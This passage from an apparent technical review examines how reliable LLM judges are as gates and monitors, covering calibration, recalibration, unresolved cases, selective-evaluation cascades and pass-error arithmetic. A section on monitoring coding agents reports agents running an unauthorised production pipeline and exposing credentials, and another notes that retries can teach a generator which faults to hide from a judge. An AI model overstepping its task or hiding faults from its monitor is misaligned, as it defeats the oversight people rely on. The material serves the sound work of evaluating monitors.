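| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1 | 3.3 | +1.1 |
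| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2 | 8.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1 | 11.2 | −0.3 |

Calibration error fell for all ten judges. The older models lost some balanced accuracy, while most of the newer ones gained a little. Nearly all the improvement came from the warning, since asking for both arguments hardly changed the error by itself. But newer models weren't consistently better calibrated. With the new prompt, Sonnet 4.6 had more than twice the error of Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-5.4 had twice that of GPT-4.1.

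The warning contains no evidence about the output or about how often this judge has been wrong, so it probably works by lowering stated confidence in general. It could make a well-calibrated judge underconfident. Balanced accuracy barely changed, which suggests the judges didn't become much better at recognising unfaithful text.

### Severity scores for coding agents

Some judges give a severity score instead of a probability, so calibration means something different for them. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 judges on 2,904 records of coding sessions. A language model had altered real sessions to include failures such as exposed passwords, unauthorised deletions or ignored instructions. Each judge was told what type of failure to look for, but not what had been inserted, and scored the session from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic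 harm).

Apollo Research compared judge scores with reference scores, because a score of 8 on this scale doesn't mean that the judge should be right 80% of the time. The reference scores came from a longer process in which several models knew about the inserted failure and corrected each other's work. Apollo used rank correlation, which shows whether a judge puts the sessions in the right order, and the average distance from the reference, which matters if every score above a fixed number triggers a review.

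With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both had a rank correlation of 0.89 and were typically about one point away from the reference. GPT-5.4 Mini had a correlation of 0.72, Claude Haiku 4.5 had 0.69 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 0.67. Turning reasoning on raised the small models' correlations by 0.06 to 0.09 but made little difference to the strongest models.

Judges that rank sessions similarly can still place the same session on different sides of a threshold. Apollo Research describes one session in which an agent had to fix a bug but also ran a full production pipeline, making hard-to-reverse changes to live data. In another, an agent saved a website token in a file after correctly noting that such tokens are public.

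| Judge | Unauthorised production run (reference 8) | Public token saved (reference 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

If scores of 7 or more triggered a review, the Claude judges would miss the production run and GPT-5.5 would also flag the harmless token. Sonnet 4.6 recognised the violation but called it minor because the fix had worked, so its low score reflects its threshold for severity. Apollo Research chose these sessions to illustrate disagreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro does well on both sessions, but Apollo Research advises against using it as the only judge.

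Running the same judge again barely reduced the average error for most models, because repetition cancels random variation but not the judge's bias. Averaging different models worked better, especially models from different companies. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 together had a rank correlation of 0.91. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 tended to make the same mistakes. Their scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.93) than any judge's scores did with the reference, so agreement between related judges is weak evidence that they are right.

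The study's main weakness is that language models also produced the reference scores. Apollo Research adjusted the scoring process until the results matched its staff's view in 99 of 100 cases reviewed by hand. But a bias that the judges share with the reference models would still look like accuracy. The study is more reliable for comparing judges than for estimating how many real failures a judge would catch.

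### Recalibration and new kinds of work

If a judge's confidence is consistently too high, a team can correct it afterwards with a formula fitted on labelled verdicts. The usual methods start from the log-odds of the confidence s, which is ln(s / (1 − s)), and convert the result back with the sigmoid:

temperature scaling: new confidence = sigmoid(log-odds(s) / T)

Platt scaling: new confidence = sigmoid(a × log-odds(s) + b)

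Fitting means choosing T, or a and b, so that the new figures match the labels as well as possible. For the 200 passes that were right 80% of the time, a T of about 2.1 turns 95% into 80%. Temperature scaling leaves 50% unchanged and, with T above 1, moves everything else towards it. Platt scaling can also shift all the figures up or down. Neither method changes the order of the outputs as long as a is positive, so the AUC stays the same and the judge doesn't get better at finding faults.

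A formula that is correct for one set of outputs can be wrong for another even if the judge behaves identically. In the 1,000-output example, a pass is right 94% of the time. If half the outputs were invalid and the TPR and TNR stayed the same, the judge would pass 480 of 500 valid outputs and 375 of 500 invalid ones, so a pass would be right only 56% of the time. A team that had recalibrated passes to 94% would be overconfident by 38 points.

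In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested how often this kind of correction fails when the task changes. On eight tasks, including arithmetic, summarising and programming, their judges estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers fitted each formula on 24 labelled answers from one task and applied it to another. They ran 1,176 transfers with 13 judges, and the table covers the main 448, which used eight small open models.

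| Correction | Average Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | – |
| Platt scaling from one other task | 0.362 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling from one other task | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling from the seven other tasks | 0.251 | 17% |
| Platt scaling from 16 labels on the new task | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling from 16 labels on the new task | 0.243 | 9% |

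Sixteen labels from the new task were more useful than 24 from another. With temperature scaling in both cases, the results were 9% and 13%. The paper's summary emphasises a wider contrast, 9% against 34%, but the 34% comes from Platt scaling. Much of the harm therefore came from Platt scaling's ability to shift every confidence score in the wrong direction.

The gains also look less impressive because the best corrections roughly matched the Brier score of 0.25 that a judge would get by stating 50% for every answer. These judges had an average AUC of only 0.61, so there was little discrimination to preserve, and the corrections seem to have worked mainly by removing extreme confidence figures.

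Reusing a correction from another task was riskier when the judge's confidence figures were already better. For four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on another task made the figures worse in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it worsened the average Brier score from 0.232 to 0.284, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task improved the score to 0.180 and never made it worse. The exact Sonnet figures are uncertain because they come from one judge with 24 test answers per task.

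Afrin and Shihab also tested whether the difference between two tasks in the share of correct answers could predict when a correction would fail. This difference had a correlation of 0.25 with the change in Brier score after Platt scaling, with a confidence interval that included zero. The correlation fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. They give a simple example of how this check can fail. A judge gives half the answers a 25% chance of being correct and the rest a 75% chance, and is perfectly calibrated on the first task. On a new task, the answers it rates at 25% are correct 75% of the time, and those it rates at 75% are correct 25% of the time. Half the answers are correct on each task, so the difference is zero, but every rating on the new task is wrong by 50 percentage points. Unlabelled outputs can't reveal the reversal either, because the judge's scores look the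 same on both tasks.

Recalibration can also disrupt a gate that keeps its old threshold. In one test, the gate accepted answers that scored at least 0.5. Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks hardly changed the order of the answers, but it reduced the share the gate accepted from 74% to 37% and increased the total cost of the gate's decisions. A team that recalibrates its judge has to set the gate's threshold again.

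Sixteen labels may be enough to correct a large general bias, but they are too few to show that a gate's most confident passes are safe. By the same calculation as for seeded errors, a team would need to check about 60 of those passes independently, and find all of them valid, to conclude with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of such passes are wrong.

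## Detecting that the judge has not resolved the question

A team can tell from a low confidence score that a verdict is doubtful, but not why. A case can stay unresolved because evidence is missing, because the evidence conflicts, because the marking standard can reasonably be read in more than one way, or because the question is too hard for the judge. The table gives an example of each from the judging of comments on student programs.

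| Why the case is unresolved | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence is missing | The judge can't see the assignment, so it doesn't know whether the sum should include n | Retrieve the assignment |
| Evidence conflicts | The assignment says to include n, but the teacher's tests expect a sum without it | Report the conflict to the teacher |
| The standard is ambiguous | The comment gives away the whole solution, and the rubric asks only for "helpful" comments | Clarify the rubric |
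| The judge lacks the ability | The suggested repair is a long recursive function that the judge can't trace | Run the code, or escalate to a stronger judge or a person |

Retrieving more documents is wasted effort when the unresolved question is what "helpful" means, and a stronger model may hide the problem by picking one reading with more confidence. New evidence sometimes resolves a conflict, as when a note from the teacher corrects the tests. If the judge already has everything relevant, it can only report the conflict.

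A judge that must answer valid or invalid can't express these differences. If it leans towards passing, the student sees all four comments, and the log records four passes that look like any others.

Human labels can lose the same information. Suppose ten teachers label the comment that gives away the solution, and six choose "valid" and four choose "invalid". They may hold firm opposing views, or all ten may think either label is defensible and have picked one because the form required it. The second situation is called rating indeterminacy. A team can detect it by letting labellers tick every label they consider reasonable. If most tick both, a judge that answers "invalid" hasn't made a mistake, although scoring it against the majority label would count it as one.

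### Taking a side on mixed evidence

The simplest way to detect an unresolved case is to let the judge label it as unresolved. *Cherry-pick Override* tested whether judges use that option on 285 claims from AVeriTeC, a public dataset of claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated. Each judge received a claim with the evidence that human annotators had collected, and had to classify the evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it, conflicting or insufficient. The dataset labels 150 of the claims as conflicting, 35 as insufficient and 100 as supported or refuted.

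| Judge | Took a side on conflicting evidence | The same, with a neutral prompt | Took a side on insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 63% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 64% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 63% | 29% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 59% | 20% |

The main prompt, used for the first and last columns, strongly encouraged judges to report conflict. It listed four situations that count as conflicting, instructed the judge not to label such a case a refutation, and gave three worked examples, all conflicting. The neutral prompt only named the four answers and described each in a few words.

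With the detailed prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly chose a side 51 fewer times but apparently reported false conflicts nine more times on the 100 one-sided claims. The paper also describes the change in false conflicts as a decrease, but its table and an earlier passage indicate an increase. Part of the difference between the prompts may come from the dataset's definition of conflict, which includes claims that are literally true but leave out important context. A judge that hasn't been told this could reasonably call such a claim supported.

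To find out whether the judges had missed the conflict, the study asked them in a fresh conversation only whether the evidence contained important material on both sides, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both sides in 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had taken a side, and Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. On one-sided claims they had judged correctly, they reported two sides only 8% and 12% of the time. These two judges could therefore usually recognise the conflict when asked, though that doesn't prove they had recognised it while reaching their verdicts. The test was unreliable for the other two judges, which confirmed only 56% and 54% of the conflicts they had reported themselves.

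Listing the evidence for and against a claim made three of the four judges less likely to take a side when the evidence conflicted. The share of conflicting claims on which the judge took a side fell from 29% to 18% for GPT-5.6 Terra, from 30% to 22% for Sonnet 5 and from 48% to 39% for gpt-oss-120b. When the judges still took a side, they often ruled against evidence on their own lists, as GPT-5.6 Terra did in 18 of 27 cases and Sonnet 5 in 23 of 33. GPT-5.6 Terra's false reports of conflict also rose from 9% to 20% of one-sided claims, so it wrongly took a side 17 fewer times but wrongly reported conflict 11 more times. Only gpt-oss-120b improved without any increase in false reports.

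A confidence threshold would not have caught these errors reliably. An older panel of three models, deciding by majority, averaged 90% confidence when it took a side on 28 conflicting claims and 93% when it judged one-sided claims correctly. It rejected, with 96% confidence, the claim that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods.

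Many people would also call that claim refuted, so the labels are somewhat doubtful. Two reviewers tried to identify which of 20 claims had a conflict that a judge should report. One chose three and the other chose two, with no overlap. In a separate reading, one person found that nine of the 20 had no definite truth condition, mostly because they gave no date or used undefined words such as "secure" or "unfair". Some of the judges' apparent errors may therefore come from an ambiguous standard. The evidence that judges underuse the option to report conflict is good, but the exact rates depend on labels that nobody has independently confirmed.

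An undecided option can reveal any of the four reasons a judge might not resolve a question, if the judge detects the problem and the list of answers includes it. The judges here could report only missing or conflicting evidence. A team could add answers for an unclear rubric and for a question the judge can't work out, but a judge that can't assess an output may also fail to detect that limitation.

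### Deciding without the evidence

Cases of missing evidence are easier to test because a researcher can create them by removing the evidence. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave judges 300 AVeriTeC claims, each with a packet of passages. One version of the packet contained the annotators' evidence, usually mixed with passages written for other claims. The other contained only passages written for other claims, chosen for similarity to the claim being judged. The prompt told the judges to use only these passages, not their memory, and to answer "not enough information" if evidence was missing.

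With the evidence withheld, a 9-billion-parameter (9B) Qwen 3.5 judge still decided 43 of the 300 claims, and the 27B version decided 21. The 9B judge matched the reference label on 27 of its 43 verdicts, and the 27B judge on 17 of its 21. Verdicts unrelated to the claims would have matched only about 15 and 7 times, respectively, because 35% of the claims were supported and 35% were refuted.

Recalled knowledge is an obvious explanation, since the claims and their fact-checks are public. But a judge could also get this result by guessing from how plausible a claim sounds, or by using information in the substitute passages, which the researchers could not guarantee were uninformative. The 9B judge repeated 33 of its 43 verdicts when it had the real evidence, which is consistent with all three explanations. A team could distinguish these explanations by removing the passages and by testing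 claims about invented people. If the judge still gives verdicts on those claims, it can't be recalling facts about the people in them.

Even if memory explains every one of these verdicts, the judges didn't follow the instruction to rely on the evidence. A judge used as a gate that fills gaps from memory may approve details that have changed since its training.

The 27B judge's better result in this test seems to reflect a stricter threshold for deciding, with no better ability to detect missing evidence. It decided fewer claims even when the evidence was present, 146 compared with 203 for the 9B judge. The d-prime values, calculated from the shares of claims decided with and without the evidence, were 1.44 for the 27B judge and 1.52 for the 9B judge. Because it decided less often, the 27B judge also gave fewer correct answers on the full packets, 156 compared with 186. The researchers had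 developed the prompt with the 9B model, which may have favoured it, and they ran compressed versions of both models with reasoning turned off.

Missing evidence can be hard to tell from an ambiguous standard. In one case, a claim said that two named men who had thrown bacon at a mosque were sentenced to eight months in jail. A passage confirmed the sentence but referred to the men only as "the pair". The 27B judge answered that there was not enough information because the names were missing, while the 9B judge accepted the claim, which matched the reference label. Whether anything was missing depends on how much of a claim the evidence has to establish, which a rubric can specify.

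### Repeated runs and reworded prompts

A verdict that varies between repeated runs can also point to an unresolved case. Variation suggests that the evidence lies close to the judge's threshold, which can happen for any of the four reasons. Repeating the runs can't show which reason applies, and it misses mistakes that the judge makes every time.

Pavlíček and colleagues ran the 9B judge five times, with the passages in a different order each time. All five verdicts agreed on 200 of the 300 claims, and the majority verdict was right on 196, compared with 186 for a single run. They didn't repeat this with the evidence withheld, so it is unknown whether variation between runs would have exposed the 43 unsupported verdicts.

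Verdicts can also vary for reasons unrelated to the case. *Cherry-pick Override* sent the same prompts to gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services, with settings meant to remove randomness, and got the same verdict on only 217 of 279 claims. A team should therefore measure how often identical inputs produce different verdicts on its own system before treating variation as a sign that the judge is unsure.

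Rewording the prompt can reveal an ambiguous standard only if the new wording changes how the judge interprets that standard. Paraphrases that keep the word "helpful" may all lead the judge to the same unstated interpretation. It would be more informative to run the judge once with a rubric that allows comments to give away the solution and once with a rubric that forbids it. If the verdict changes with the rubric, someone has to choose between the two readings. None of the studies here tested this procedure.

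Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, varied the examples in the prompt using a method called Simulated Annotators. The judge sees a few choices made by one human annotator, then chooses the better of two answers. It repeats this with examples from other annotators, and its confidence is the average probability of the most favoured answer across these runs. On a set of chatbot answers, the method reduced GPT-4 Turbo's calibration error from 21.7 to 9.5 points. Examples with randomly assigned labels reduced the error to 11.3, so most of the improvement didn't depend on imitating particular people.

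The method seems to detect some cases where people disagree. Jung and colleagues collected several human opinions on each pair of chatbot answers. An average of 90% of people chose the majority answer on pairs the system judged, compared with 82% on pairs it set aside. The method can therefore help find ambiguous standards, although people may also disagree about a pair because it is difficult to judge.

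### Arguing each side first

Wagner, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether a judge keeps its verdict after reading an argument for the opposite one. Their method, confusion-based uncertainty, works as follows for a judge that answers valid or invalid:

1. The judge writes an argument that the output is valid and another that it is invalid, each time under the instruction that this answer is correct.
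2. The judge reads one argument at a time, and the system records the probability of each answer.
3. The system averages each answer's probability over the two arguments.
4. If exactly one answer's average reaches a chosen threshold, and the judge also gave that answer originally, the case counts as low uncertainty. Every other case counts as high uncertainty.

The table shows two invented comments with a threshold of 0.8.

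| | Probability of "valid" after the argument for valid | Probability of "valid" after the argument for invalid | Average | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment A | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.94 | Low |
| Comment B | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.52 | High |

The judge's answer for comment A stays the same whichever argument it is given, but its answer for comment B changes to match the argument. With n possible answers, the method needs n calls to write the arguments and n² to collect the probabilities, for a total of six calls with two answers and 30 with a five-point scale.

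When Llama 3 70B judged whether answers to deliberately tricky questions were true, its verdicts matched the human label 78% of the time. They matched in 91% of low-uncertainty cases and 50% of the rest, so about two-thirds of the cases must have had low uncertainty. The method barely helped with ratings of news summaries, where the same model matched the human rating 25% of the time overall and 26% in low-uncertainty cases. On a third dataset, every low-uncertainty verdict was right, but fewer than 10% of cases qualified.

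These results are probably optimistic, because the researchers tuned the threshold for each dataset and model and describe no separate test data. The models are also old.

High uncertainty can come from any of the four reasons, or from deference. A judge that could assess the output correctly may still give way to a confident argument, as the judges in the study of false expert notes did. Low uncertainty doesn't prove the verdict correct, because a judge can be confident and wrong. The arguments may reveal the reason for uncertainty better than the score. If both arguments cite real evidence, the evidence may conflict, while arguments that differ only over the meaning of a word in the rubric suggest an ambiguous standard.

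Pavlíček and colleagues tried a more elaborate procedure called a Tribunal. Two roles quote passages that they say support or refute the claim, and an auditor reads the quotations without knowing what they are supposed to show. A program reaches a verdict only if the auditor and the role that supplied the quotation agree on what it shows. With the 9B model in every role, the Tribunal left 132 of the 300 claims undecided even when the evidence was present, including 63 that the ordinary 9B judge had right.

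Requiring quotations didn't prevent unsupported verdicts. With the evidence withheld, the all-9B Tribunal decided 38 claims and the single judge decided 43, a difference that could be chance. The all-9B Tribunal rejected one claim, that a year of veganism saves 365 animals, by quoting a passage about a prank website called React 365. With the 27B model as auditor, the Tribunal decided 25 claims and left the vegan one undecided.

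### Disagreement between different models

Using several models can reveal a case that exceeds one judge's ability, if another model can solve it. It can also reveal conflicting evidence if the models weigh it differently, or an ambiguous standard if they read it differently. If the models share a reading, as the judges in the Thai bar exam study largely did, using several won't reveal the ambiguity.

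Models from different developers can also make the same mistakes. Pavlíček and colleagues found that the 27B Qwen judge and Google's Gemma 4 31B were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong answer on 115. At least 87 of those shared answers must have been "not enough information", because the Qwen judge gave only 28 wrong answers of any other kind. Most of the shared errors were therefore overcautious and would lead a gate to hold back too much work. Such errors are less dangerous than shared false passes, but a check for disagreement would miss both.

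A majority vote can discard a useful warning from a single judge. In *Cherry-pick Override*, all three members' votes are known for 27 of the conflicting claims on which the older panel took a side. The members agreed on 14 of these, but on the other 13, one member answered that the evidence was conflicting or insufficient and was outvoted. Reporting a conflict whenever any member did so reduced the share of conflicting claims on which the panel took a side from 19% to 10%, but it also reduced accuracy on one-sided claims from 78% to 67%. That rule may suit a system that sends conflicts to a person, but it would waste that person's time if most of the reported conflicts were false.

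Each of these signals can have several causes, so a team has to look for the cause separately. A program can first check that the judge received every document it needs. The team can then ask the judge for quotations supporting each side and try the competing readings of the rubric before sending the case to a stronger model. If one of these changes settles the verdict, it suggests what the problem was, but the new verdict still needs checking.

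### Choosing which verdicts to accept

A system can decline to act on doubtful verdicts without knowing why they are doubtful. Jung and colleagues call this selective evaluation. The system accepts a verdict only if the judge's confidence reaches a threshold, which the team chooses on labelled cases so that, for new cases:

P(judge agrees with the human majority | confidence ≥ threshold) ≥ 1 − α

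Here α is the highest rate of disagreement with people the team will tolerate among accepted verdicts. The labelled cases are a random sample, and an unlucky sample could make the judge look better than it is. The chance that the method chooses a threshold that misses the target is at most δ. With α and δ both at 0.1, at least 90% of samples would lead to a threshold at which the judge agrees with people on at least 90% of accepted verdicts.

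The procedure starts with a very high threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it counts the accepted verdicts and the disagreements among them, then calculates an upper bound on the true disagreement rate, in the same way as for seeded errors but with δ in place of 5%. It stops when the bound exceeds α and keeps the last threshold that passed. The table shows three steps from an invented example.

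| Confidence threshold | Verdicts accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| 90% | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| 85% | 300 | 27 | 9.0% | 11.5% |

A team with an α of 10% would choose the 90% threshold. If it looked only at the observed rate, it would choose 85%, where the true rate of disagreement could well be above 10%.

The judges are arranged in a cascade. A cheap model judges each case first, and cases where its confidence is below its threshold go to a stronger model. If the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict. Each model has its own threshold, and the guarantee covers the whole cascade.

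Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo on two sets of human preferences. They split each set at random 1,000 times, using 500 cases to choose thresholds and the rest for testing. The table compares the cascade with GPT-4 Turbo alone, using a threshold based only on the observed rate. Coverage is the share of cases that receive a verdict.

| Task and target agreement | Method | Coverage | Splits that met the target |
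|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 90% | Cascade with upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Summaries, 90% | GPT-4 Turbo with observed rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% | Cascade with upper bound | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% | GPT-4 Turbo with observed rate | 60.9% | 54.4% |

The guarantee held about as often as the theory requires, with little or no loss of coverage. But more than a third of the cases received no verdict, so a team would need another way to handle them. With five simulated annotators, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 Turbo once per case. With one annotator, it cost 0.66 times as much and still covered 60.9% of the chatbot answers.

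The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases come from the same source as the cases the judge will later assess. Jung and colleagues relaxed this assumption by choosing thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and testing them on answers from another, and the cascade still met its target more than 90% of the time. This result is encouraging for a change of chatbot but is weaker evidence for a change of task. In Afrin and Shihab's study, changing the task often made the recalibrated confidence figures worse.

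A cascade also sends every doubtful case to a stronger model, as if the problem were always the first judge's ability. A stronger model given the same incomplete input lacks the same evidence, and its greater confidence may come from memory or from an unstated interpretation of the rubric. The team should therefore check for missing documents and ambiguous rules before escalating a case.

### What the guarantee covers

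The guarantee applies to the average across accepted verdicts, so a judge that passes everything can meet it when most outputs are valid. If 92.5% are valid and the target is 90%, that judge would qualify at full coverage more often than not when tested on a sample of 500 correctly labelled outputs. In Jung and colleagues' tests, people chose between two answers, so a judge that always favoured one position would fail. A team with mostly valid outputs should calculate the bound separately for passes and set α well below the share of invalid outputs.

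The guarantee is also only of agreement with people, which is the same as correctness only where people can tell what is correct. In the earlier example, labellers missed the faults in 100 comments that contained convincing blocks of code. Selective evaluation would certify the judge that had learned to pass such comments, and would accept all 100.

The calculation doesn't depend on where the labels come from, so a team can replace human preferences with ground truth, such as the results of a reliable test suite, and use the same procedure to limit the rate of incorrect verdicts. The procedure still needs labelled cases that represent the judge's future work, and strict targets require many of them. With δ at 0.1, a 1% limit requires at least 230 accepted cases with no errors.

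Ground truth may not exist for the cases that matter most. If the rubric has two reasonable readings, no label is correct until someone chooses between them. If the experts can't settle a case, a team will usually leave it out of the labelled sample. The calibration cases are then easier than the ones the judge is used on, and the guarantee doesn't cover the kind of output the team left out.

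## What a gate lets through, and the risk when no reviewer can tell

People who rely on a gate see only the outputs it passes, so they most need to know what share of those are wrong. That share depends on the judge's TPR and TNR, and also on the share of incoming outputs that are invalid, b:

wrong share of passes = b × (1 − TNR) / (b × (1 − TNR) + (1 − b) × TPR)

The table applies this to the judge from the 1,000-output example and to a stronger judge, which has the rates GPT-5 reached when it judged agents' work using self-grounded verification.

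| Incoming outputs that are invalid | Wrong passes, example judge (TPR 96%, TNR 25%) | Wrong passes, stronger judge (TPR 85%, TNR 87%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 6% | 1% |
| 20% | 16% | 4% |
| 50% | 44% | 13% |
| 80% | 76% | 38% |

If a team tests a gate on easy assignments and then uses it on hard ones, a much larger share of the outputs it passes can therefore be wrong, even if the judge's two rates don't change. The real share could be higher than the table suggests, because a judge will probably miss more faults in work that is hard to follow.

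A pass multiplies the odds that an output is invalid by (1 − TNR) / TPR. This factor is 0.15 for the stronger judge but 0.78 for the example judge, so a team learns very little from the example judge's passes.

### Retries

Many systems let the generator try again after a rejection. Suppose a task is too hard for the generator, so every attempt is wrong. The example judge passes each wrong attempt 75% of the time. If its verdicts on successive attempts are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of k attempts is 1 − 0.25^k, which is 94% for two attempts and 98% for three. For the stronger judge, which passes each wrong attempt 13% of the time, the chance is 24% for two attempts and 50% for five.

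The next table assumes that half the tasks are beyond the generator and that it always does the other half correctly.

| Attempts allowed | Wrong passes, example judge | Wrong passes, stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 13% |
| 2 | 48% | 20% |
| 5 | 50% | 33% |

With enough attempts, nearly everything passes, and the share of wrong outputs rises to 50%, the same as without a gate. Of the outputs that pass on the second attempt, 83% are wrong with the example judge, because most tasks that reach a second attempt are ones the generator can't do.

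Real retries can be better or worse than this. If the generator resubmits almost the same output, the judge will often repeat its verdict, so fewer wrong outputs get through. If the judge's comments help the generator fix the fault, retries are useful, as they were for the web agents that received better feedback. But the comments can also show the generator which faults to hide. A team should have the gate record the number of attempts, and measure the share of wrong outputs separately for those that passed on the first attempt and those that passed later. The judge doesn't need to see the count, which could bias it as an old score could.

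### Pass, reject or hold

A gate needs a rule for cases where the judge can't decide or gives an unusable reply. Some teams have one they never chose. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) describes such a rule in the researchers' own software, which had two judges debate which of two answers was better. If the program couldn't read a judge's first reply, it recorded a vote for answer A. If it couldn't read a later reply, it kept the previous verdict. The debates appeared to raise accuracy by as much as 32 percentage points, but the program hadn't stored the raw replies or logged its failures, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the change came from these defaults.

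Suppose the judge leaves 100 outputs undecided, and 30 of them are invalid. A gate that passes them all releases 30 invalid outputs, while one that rejects them all discards 70 valid ones. If a wrong rejection counts as 1 unit of harm and a false pass as 10, the average harm per output is 3 units for passing them all and 0.7 for rejecting them all.

The gate can also hold the cases for a reviewer, which is worthwhile if a review costs less than 0.7 and the reviewer can settle every case. If the reviewer can settle only 60% and the gate rejects the rest, a review is worth at most 0.42 (0.6 × 0.7). If the reviewer can't settle any, holding the cases only adds cost and delay, unless new evidence arrives.

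Whether rejection is a safe default depends on the task. Withholding a comment from a student does little harm, but rejecting a correct security fix leaves the software vulnerable. Holding output for review can also amount to rejecting it if the queue grows faster than anyone reads it.

### Correcting the pass rate

A team can rearrange the equation behind the regression on student feedback to estimate the true share of valid outputs from the judge's pass rate:

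corrected pass rate = (observed pass rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

For the example judge, a change of one percentage point in the observed rate changes the estimate by almost five points. An observed rate of 97% would give an impossible estimate of 105%, which would suggest that the sample was unusual or that the judge's rates had changed.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which first appeared in November 2025, provide a confidence interval for the corrected rate. It accounts for chance variation both in the new outputs and in the labelled ones used to measure the judge. Apart from small adjustments to the counts, it extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, where:

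standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − g)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + g² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Here p is the observed pass rate on n new outputs, g is the corrected rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled invalid and valid outputs.

With 1,000 new outputs and 100 labelled outputs of each kind, the interval for the example judge is 92.5% plus or minus 18 points. Running the judge on unlimited new outputs would reduce the margin only to 17 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labels. If the team ignored the judge and had people label 200 randomly chosen new outputs, the margin would be about four points.

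Lee and colleagues work out when the judge is worth using for this purpose. If its TPR and TNR are equal, the corrected estimate never beats the same number of human labels unless both rates are above about 85%. At 90%, the judge helps when between 17% and 83% of outputs are valid, and at 95% it helps when between 6% and 94% are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for judges.

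In repeated tests on Chatbot Arena, the 95% intervals contained a model's true win rate between 95% and 99% of the time. But they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

Like the regression, the correction by Lee and colleagues needs the judge's TPR and TNR to stay the same on new outputs, so it can fail if a new generator makes different kinds of mistakes. It still works if the share of valid outputs changes, which is an advantage over several other methods.

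Even a perfect correction can tell the team only that about 56 of the 944 passes are wrong, not which ones.

### Certifying a failure rate

Before releasing a generator, a team may only need to know that its failure rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this that combines a small set of human labels with a large set of judge verdicts. The test starts by assuming that the generator fails at least as often as the limit L allows, and certifies it only if the judge rejects too few outputs for that to be plausible. At the limit, the judge's expected rejection rate is:

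rejection rate at the limit = (1 − TPR) + (TPR + TNR − 1) × L

For the example judge and a limit of 10%, this is 6.1%. The observed rate has to be lower by a margin that allows for chance in both sets of data. With 10,000 judge verdicts and 100 labelled outputs of each kind, the margin is about three percentage points, so the judge must reject no more than about 3.1% of outputs.

This judge wrongly rejects 4% of valid outputs, so a generator that never made a mistake would pass the test only about three times in ten, when chance in the labelled sample moved the threshold in its favour. The same generator would always pass a test that used 200 human labels and no judge, and would almost always pass with a judge whose TPR and TNR were both 95%.

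Feng and colleagues tried the test on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers. It kept the rate of wrongful certificates near the intended 5%, and with good judges it certified more of the acceptable models than human labels alone did. Prediction-powered inference, a competing method, usually certified even more of them, but it reveals less about the judge. The 5% is approximate, despite the paper's claim of a finite-sample guarantee, because the guarantee includes an error term that disappears only as the samples grow. Feng and colleagues also warn that the calculation may be inaccurate when failures are rare, which is when a team would most want a certificate.

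### Why more judges may add little

If a judge is right 70% of the time, a majority of three such judges should be right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. This calculation assumes their errors are independent. If the judges all miss the same faults, the majority vote will miss them too.

Yang and colleagues model this with a beta-binomial jury. Each case has its own probability q that a judge gets it right. If p is the judges' average accuracy and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then q follows a beta distribution across cases with parameters p × s and (1 − p) × s, where s = 1/ρ − 1. When ρ is zero, every case has the same q and the votes are independent. As ρ approaches 1, q moves towards 0 or 1, so either every judge gets a case right or every judge gets it wrong. The table shows the accuracy of a majority vote when p is 70%.

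| Correlation between errors | One judge | Three judges | Five judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 72.2% | 72.9% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 70.4% | 70.6% |

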